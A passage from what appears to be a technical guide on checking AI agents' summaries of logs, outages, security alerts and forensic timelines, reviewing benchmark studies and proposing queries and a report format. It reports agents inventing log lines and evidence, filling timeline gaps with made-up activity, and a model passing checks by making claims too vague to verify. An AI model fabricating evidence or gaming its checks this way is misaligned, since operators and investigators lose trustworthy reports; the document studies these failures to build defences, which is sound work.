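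Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to judge whether a document supports a claim. The model writes out its reasoning and an explanation, then labels the claim as faithful or hallucinated. Training rewarded both correct labels and explanations that helped a weaker model reach the right label.

Si and colleagues measured performance with F1, which combines precision P (the share of flags that are right) with recall R (the share of errors that the checker flags):

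F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 averages this score for the two labels, so a checker can't do well by calling everything faithful. The figures below are averages over 12 sets of documents and claims:

| Checker | Claims as written | Claims split first |
|---|---|---|
| FaithLens | 86.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | 85.9 |
| MiniCheck, an earlier 7-billion-parameter checker | 80.7 | 80.8 |
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 76.6 |

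FaithLens matched GPT-5.2, a much larger model, and cost about $0.10 for 1,200 claims, compared with $15.30 for GPT-5.2. Splitting sentences made almost no difference to any checker's score, but it can still help after a checker flags a sentence, because it shows which part needs fixing.

These tests used documents such as news articles and meeting transcripts. Huang and Lane (2026), in *SHAM-Bench*, used a wider mix of 6,461 texts, including descriptions generated from structured records in JSON, which many tools return. They didn't test FaithLens, but they did test MiniCheck. These are F1 scores for finding the sentences that contain unsupported content, on a scale from 0 to 1:

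| Checker | Average of six tasks | Text based on JSON records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, prompted, with reasoning | 0.691 | 0.635 |
| RAGTruth detector | 0.638 | 0.752 |
| MiniCheck | 0.632 | 0.492 |
| AlignScore | 0.595 | 0.290 |

The RAGTruth detector did best on the JSON records, but its training data came from the same dataset as the test data. About three-quarters of AlignScore's flags on those records were wrong. Huang and Lane think this is because AlignScore's training data included no JSON. Developers should test a checker on their own tools' output before relying on it.

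Locating the exact unsupported words was harder, and the best score, again for the RAGTruth detector, was 0.518. Some of the shortfall comes from the human labels. GPT-5-mini completely missed about a quarter of the passages people had marked, but another model that reviewed those misses attributed 64 per cent of them to labelling errors.

*ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on answers written from tool output. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi 2.6 had average F1 scores of about 65 out of 100 for detecting and classifying errors. They scored only 38 to 58 on answers that left out something the user had asked for. A model with only 2 billion parameters, trained on the same kind of data, averaged 95. Its advantage might not carry over to natural errors, because most of the errors in both the training and test data were artificial. In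 an early version of the data, 99 per cent of the answers with one kind of error ended with "Would you like...", so a checker could have recognised the error from those words alone. Ivanov and colleagues removed that clue, but others may remain.

Whole agent runs are even harder to check. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, planted errors in agents' plans, tool calls and readings of results. Half of the test runs were clean, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The best of 14 models, GPT-5.4, scored 72.4 per cent in English. Newer models may do better, but a model's verdict on a long run shouldn't be treated as proof.

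### The five claims in the log summary

Applying the rules of each method by hand to the original log summary gives these results:

| Claim | Values in code | Receipts | Support model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1181 timed out at 02:14:31 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Three orders failed | Passes, because counting the timeouts shown gives three | Flagged, because the search returned five lines, not three | Should be flagged, because 43 matches are hidden |
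| The full pool caused the timeouts | Passes, with no value to look up | Flagged, because the pool was at 95% | Should be flagged, because the log gives no cause |
| There were no payment errors | Passes, with no value to look up | Flagged, because the search returned results | Should be flagged, because the output doesn't address it |
| An engineer restarted the pool | Passes, with no value to look up | Passes if the model tags it as tool output | Should be flagged, because the line names nobody |

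All four bad claims pass the code comparison. The Monitor wouldn't start, because the log search returned no error. If it did start, the correct order number would be enough to pass its search for values, which flags a summary only when none of the main values appears.

The receipt check flags the count because three orders does not match the number of lines returned. This is a poor reason, since the check would also flag the correct sentence "Three of the five entries shown are order timeouts". It handles the causal claim better, but if the model changed "full" to "at 95 per cent", the claim would pass with its cause still unproven. The mention of the engineer passes because the receipt has no field for who restarted the pool.

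Only the support model should catch all four, but it is the least predictable of the three. It also needs the header, because Jeffries's verifiers accepted false totals when the tool's wording hid the tool's limits.

Receipts are still useful for checking claims about the agent's own work, such as a claim to have searched the payment service's log. A developer can therefore run the code and receipt checks first, since they take very little compute, and use the support model for the remaining claims.

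### After a flag

The runtime can have the model revise the claim, remove it, fetch more evidence or refuse to answer. None of these studies compares the four options, but the log claims show when each is appropriate.

Revision suits a claim that is partly right, such as the one about the pool. The runtime sends the model the claim and the reason for the flag, and the model rewrites the claim to match the log. Models vary in how well they correct errors. In the encyclopaedia-style texts that Qiu and colleagues used, Gemini 3.1 Pro properly corrected 86 per cent of the English errors it had located, while Llama-3.1-8B corrected only 21 per cent. Those models had to correct facts from memory, so repairs should be easier when the model has the tool output. The runtime also needs to check the revised claim, since it can contain a new error.

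The model should remove only the invented detail. In the sentence about the engineer, it should remove the mention of the engineer and keep the restart, which the log records.

The agent would do better to fetch evidence for the count and the payment errors. It can count all the timeouts and search for payment errors, much as Bronder's program looked up a missing field whenever the answer depended on it. If the log server is down, the agent should decline to give a count and explain why. The reviewer in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* likewise has to report "unverified", with the reason, when it can't run the decisive check.

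How severe the response should be depends on how many flags are false. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 summaries contain an error. Two of the systems above would then produce roughly these results, if their test rates held:

| Rates taken from | Bad summaries flagged | Sound summaries flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basu's planted errors | 46 of 50 | 38 of 950 | 55% |
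| Maxwell's live runs | 48 of 50 | 363 of 950 | 12% |

With a false-alarm rate like Maxwell's, automatic blocking would withhold more than a third of the sound summaries. Maxwell's system therefore has the model try again, so a false alarm usually leads to only one more attempt. Basu lets the developer choose whether a discrepancy blocks the answer, adds a warning or has no effect, and suggests blocking for an agent that trades shares and a warning for a general assistant.

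The runtime also needs a limit on retries, because a model that keeps rewriting may eventually pass by making the claim too vague to check. Kaynar and colleagues allow one revision. If the summary of the log still fails, the runtime can show the five log lines with the header instead.

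## Summaries of logs and incident records

Showing the reader the raw log lines is a workable last resort when there are only five. In *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) studied agents that had to diagnose 335 failures from more than 523 million lines of logs, performance measurements and request traces. That is too much to read during an outage or to fit in a model's context.

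### Why logs are harder than documents

A model can usually read a whole contract, but it sees only a sample of a large log, chosen by a search or by a program that shortens the log. *LogDx-CI* (2026), a test of such programs, suggests that a poor first sample does less harm if the model can search again. With one program's shortened logs, the diagnosis score was 0.249 when the model had to answer at once, and 0.689 when an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 could make follow-up searches. The agent made an average of 2.6 searches per case. The method that scored best without follow-up searches improved only from 0.670 to 0.747 with them.

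Log lines also repeat. The 33 timeouts in the checkout log differ only in their times and order numbers, so a model that counts them by reading can easily skip one or count it twice. Shortening the log can make counting impossible. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) replaced frequent messages with their first occurrence to fit the input in the model's context. A model that sees only the timeout at 02:14:31 can't tell how many there were or that they continued after the restart. A shortened line should therefore include a count and an end time, as in "db timeout, 33 times, 02:14:31 to 02:51:09".

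One server may log local time and another UTC, and either clock may be slightly wrong. *SoK* (2026), a review of how intrusion detection on individual computers handles time, lists forensic methods that estimate a clock's error from reference sources. It also lists a 2012 timeline-building method that assumes the computer's clock is correct. In the log search, the pool warning is timestamped 24 seconds before the first timeout. If the two lines came from servers whose clocks differ by 30 seconds, the timeout may have happened first.

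A gap in a log can look like a quiet period. *The Abstention Protocol* (2026) describes a system that diagnoses network failures at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Gaikwad and Pandey note in the paper that network devices may stop reporting while restarting or upgrading their firmware, so records can go missing just when something is going wrong.

A summary can also mistake an earlier event for the cause of a later one, and a large system always has some earlier fault that could be mistaken this way. In the kind of network that Gaikwad and Pandey describe, 0.3 to 1 per cent of links normally show data loss or other trouble at any given time. In a network of 100,000 links, that is 300 to 1,000 troubled links, most of them irrelevant to any particular outage.

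### Outage diagnosis

The 335 failures come from OpenRCA, a benchmark with records from telecoms, banking and online-market systems. An agent has to find which component failed, when and why. When *OpenRCA* (Xu et al., 2025) introduced the benchmark, the best model, Claude 3.5, solved 11.34 per cent of cases. According to *DataTrace* (2026), even strong models still solve well under half.

Kim and colleagues ran five models on every case, for 1,675 runs, to find out why they failed. The models got between 3.9 and 12.5 per cent of cases fully right. Claude Opus 4.5 labelled the errors in each run, and the researchers verified its labels. A run can have several:

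| Error | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Misinterpreted the data | 71.2% |
| Skipped a relevant component or measurement | 63.9% |
| Took a symptom for the cause | 39.9% |
| Relied on one type of data | 26.9% |
| Analysed the wrong time window, mostly because of time zones | 23.3% |
| Didn't check the finding against another source | 18.6% |

The first row covers runs in which the agent retrieved data and then misinterpreted the values. Looking up the values in code wouldn't catch this.

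The researchers tried two new prompts on 70 banking cases with Claude Sonnet 4. One required a hypothesis for each type of measurement, and the other described the common errors for the agent to avoid. Neither meaningfully improved the diagnoses. With the first prompt, the agent looked at data it had been ignoring but misinterpreted that data about as often as before.

Changing the architecture helped more, though with a different problem, communication errors between models. In OpenRCA's standard agent, one model plans the investigation and another writes and runs the code, then sends back a prose summary of the output, which the planner can't check. Kim and colleagues gave the second model more of the planner's reasoning and had it return its code and full output as well as the summary. Communication errors fell by about 14 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and 15 for Claude Sonnet 4. Fully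 correct diagnoses also rose, but only from zero to two cases out of 41 for GPT-5 mini and from one to three for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Kim and colleagues attribute the misinterpretation to the shared architecture because all five models had similar rates of it, but a weakness common to the models would produce the same pattern. Kim and colleagues suggest having a separate program check the agent's interpretations against the raw data, though they didn't test one.

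*How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026), a later study of the same agent, also found that the agent often left files unopened and tended to blame the first anomaly it detected. To compare different ways of reasoning over the same evidence, the researchers computed the evidence in advance and gave it to every setup. They couldn't test the standard agent this way because it extracts its evidence as part of its reasoning.

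Riddell and colleagues made the task much easier by using software to turn the raw data into alerts first. They gave six open models 300 failures from two systems, one of them OpenRCA's online market. They used GPT-5 to judge a sample of 3,073 runs, and it flagged invented evidence, such as a log line or alert that didn't exist, in 44 to 52 per cent of them. Two of the researchers checked 30 of its judgements and largely agreed with them.

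That rate is probably higher than it would be for an ordinary incident summary, because each answer had to contain three ranked hypotheses. The researchers noticed that models added a second or third explanation when the evidence supported only one. An incident form that requires three "possible causes" could have the same effect.

The invention rate was lowest when the models investigated step by step with tools, but this didn't reliably improve their diagnoses. The best model included the right component and type of fault among its three hypotheses in at most 36 per cent of cases on one system and 9 per cent on the other. Removing the alerts about calls between services usually raised accuracy, apparently because their number distracted the models from rarer signals.

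A correct diagnosis doesn't show that the agent read the log correctly. *DataTrace* reports that a large share of correct diagnoses were ungrounded in OpenRCA's successor, which also grades the steps leading to the answer. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) examines three investigations in which the agent named the right component and cause but scored zero on collecting the expected evidence.

Scoring by word overlap can hide a wrong diagnosis. In *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a model attributed failed file uploads to a generic "backend service, API, or database" problem, when the cause was a configuration change in a load balancer. It still scored well because it described the symptoms in much the same words as the reference answer.

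### Security alerts

Security teams receive far more alerts than they can investigate fully, so someone first decides which to close and which to pass to an analyst. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this decision. The researchers replayed four days of recorded activity from a company network and took 1,247 alerts, of which 225 belonged to an attack. GPT-4.1 used one of five common methods and could search the surrounding records before deciding. Even with the best method, it dismissed 40.4 per cent of the attack alerts.

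Many of these mistakes followed searches that found nothing:

| Method | Attacks dismissed when no search returned a record | Attacks dismissed when at least one did |
|---|---|---|
| Choose each search in light of the last result | 98.6% | 30.3% |
| The same, then review the decision | 96.2% | 37.6% |
| A few searches, then one decision | 80.0% | 27.6% |

Across all five methods, 211 of the 602 missed attacks came from investigations that retrieved no records. Attacks that leave few traces may also be harder to recognise for other reasons, so the table doesn't prove that empty results caused the dismissals. However, it is consistent with the behaviour of Chethan's factory agent, which treated an empty result as a sign that nothing was wrong.

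Asking the model to review its own decisions made them less accurate overall. One form of review corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 right ones, mostly without any new evidence. Another, in which the model wrote and answered its own checking questions, corrected 25 wrong decisions and reversed 132 right ones.

Tsegai and colleagues then changed both the architecture and the rules for closing an alert. In their system, AIDA, ordinary code runs each search and records it as successful, empty or failed. One model investigates and proposes a decision, a second challenges the proposal without seeing the first model's reasoning, and a third makes the final decision. An alert can be closed only if there is evidence that the activity was harmless, or if the search was thorough enough to justify closing it.

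AIDA missed 3.1 per cent of the attacks. It sent 18.4 per cent of alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5 to 14.0 per cent for the other methods, but 18.0 per cent of alerts were real attacks. It also used nearly seven times as many tokens as the simplest method.

Most of AIDA's improvement seems to come from how its first model, the investigator, gathers and records evidence, rather than from the debate between models. On a subset of 300 alerts, the investigating model alone, with the same record of searches, had an F1 score of 0.917. The full system scored 0.952, a difference that could be due to chance. The best of the original methods had scored 0.744 on the full set. The researchers had adjusted AIDA's prompts on other alerts from the same network, which may have given it an advantage, but it also did well on a second recorded attack. It missed one attack alert there, after a search so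 narrow that it returned only the original alert, and all three models accepted the result.

Evaluations need to check whether an agent finds the important facts in the output of its searches, as well as whether it ran the right ones. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that respond to security incidents, the agent used every expected tool in every investigation. Finding the important facts was still difficult in 2025, when the best model on *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025), which has 7,542 questions about 57 tables of security logs, earned a reward of 0.606.

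### Forensic timelines

There is less evidence about timelines. *AI Agents vs. Human Investigators* (2026) illustrates the danger with a scenario about reconstructing a person's activity from partial memory images of an Android phone. The AI fills the missing periods with invented activity and produces a timeline that looks complete, while the human investigator marks the gaps. The scenario does not measure how often this error occurs, but the error could be serious because the invented activity might become part of an accusation.

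*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) examines what investigators can establish from an agent's own logs. After an automated money transfer, the tool log can show which account number the agent submitted, but the agent's explanation shows only what it wrote about the transfer. If the log doesn't link the number to a source document, a finding that names the right document is still unsupported. The paper's audit, like Bronder's puzzles, gives no credit for a lucky guess, and it counts a justified "can't be determined" separately from an unsupported assertion.

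### Accounts from real use

Because these studies use benchmarks, recorded data or constructed scenarios, they can't show how often an invented log summary has misled people during a real outage or investigation. The closest first-hand accounts concern Chethan's factory agent and the wrong archive reference in Jeffries's study, and neither involved an outage or a security log.

The Azure system that Gaikwad and Pandey describe has a long record in real use, although it uses fixed rules rather than a language model. Its predecessor added up warning signals and identified the part of the network with the highest total as the cause. Because some part always had a fault, it identified a cause in the network even when the network wasn't responsible, and its false-positive rate was 18 to 22 per cent.

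The replacement gives no answer when essential data is missing or out of date, or when signals conflict. Over three years and more than 700,000 incidents, false positives fell below 1 per cent. The share of cases in which it wrongly gave no answer fell from 10 per cent to 1.5 per cent in the latest six months. Its rules cover five kinds of network failure, so a developer couldn't simply copy them for an open question about a log. But a report answering such a question also needs a way to leave the cause undetermined.

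### What the second query must ask

Before an agent can write "three orders failed", it has to look beyond the timeouts. One order can time out several times and then go through, and another can fail for a different reason. The query therefore has to start with every order number in that hour's log and look up what happened to each:

```
SELECT l.order_id, coalesce(o.status, 'no record') AS status
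FROM  (SELECT DISTINCT order_id
       FROM   checkout_log
       WHERE  time >= '02:00:00' AND time < '03:00:00'
         AND  order_id IS NOT NULL) AS l
LEFT JOIN orders AS o ON o.id = l.order_id
WHERE  o.status IS DISTINCT FROM 'paid'
```

The left join keeps orders that the database never stored, which matters when the fault is in the database. Suppose the query returns orders 1184, 1190 and 1207, all with the status "failed". If every checkout attempt writes its order number to the log, the agent can now write "three orders failed". The original summary had the right number only by luck, because it counted orders 1181, 1182 and 1184, and the database lists the first two as paid.

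For "no payment errors", the agent has to search the payment service's own log, use the words that service writes, and convert the hour to that log's clock. It also has to find out whether the log was recording throughout. If the shop's local time is an hour ahead of UTC and the payment log uses UTC, the query is:

```
SELECT date_trunc('minute', time) AS minute,
       count(*) AS lines,
       count(*) FILTER (WHERE level = 'ERROR'
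                        OR message LIKE '%declined%') AS errors
FROM   payment_log
WHERE  time >= '01:00:00' AND time < '02:00:00'
GROUP  BY minute
```

Suppose a query for the number of errors in each minute of an hour returns 54 rows, each with zero errors. A minute without any log lines produces no row, so six minutes are missing, from 02:17 through 02:22 local time, just after the pool restarted. A query for the total number of errors would have returned zero and hidden the gap. The shop may have had no customers in those minutes. The service could write a log line every minute, even when no one is paying, so that quiet periods can be distinguished from missing logs in future.

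### Separating findings from guesses

*HunterAgent* (2026), a system for reconstructing attacks from damaged records, divides its output into a verified layer and an inferred layer, which it labels as leads for an analyst to investigate. An incident report can use the same division and add a section for what remains unknown:

```
CHECKOUT INCIDENT, 02:00 to 03:00 local time (01:00 to 02:00 UTC)

A search for "pool" in the checkout log from 02:00 to 03:00 found the connection pool at 95% at 02:14:07. A search of all lines from the same hour for "db timeout" found 33 database timeouts, 3 before the pool restarted at 02:16:40 and 30 after. Checking every order number in the log for that hour against the orders database at 09:00 showed that three orders had failed: 1184, 1190 and 1207. A search for ERROR or "declined" in the payment log from 01:00 to 02:00 UTC found no payment errors in the 54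 minutes with log lines.

One inference is that the nearly full pool may have caused the first timeouts. The warning came 24 seconds before the first timeout, which supports this, but 30 more timeouts followed the restart, which counts against it.

UNKNOWN
6. Who or what restarted the pool.
   Not in the checkout log. Next: the health check's log.
7. Whether any payments failed from 02:17 to 02:22.
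   No lines in the payment log. Next: the payment provider's records.
```

As with citations, code should fill in the source, search and time range under each observation. The model mainly contributes the inference, and the "Against" line makes it look for evidence that doesn't fit. Here that evidence is strong enough that an engineer should look for another cause before enlarging the pool.

The status of the orders needs its own timestamp because it can change. If a customer pays for order 1190 at ten o'clock, finding 3 was still correct when the agent wrote it. The report should then include a new entry alongside the old one, as in Tsegai and colleagues' search record, where later entries never overwrite earlier ones. Anyone who acted on the first version can see what has changed.
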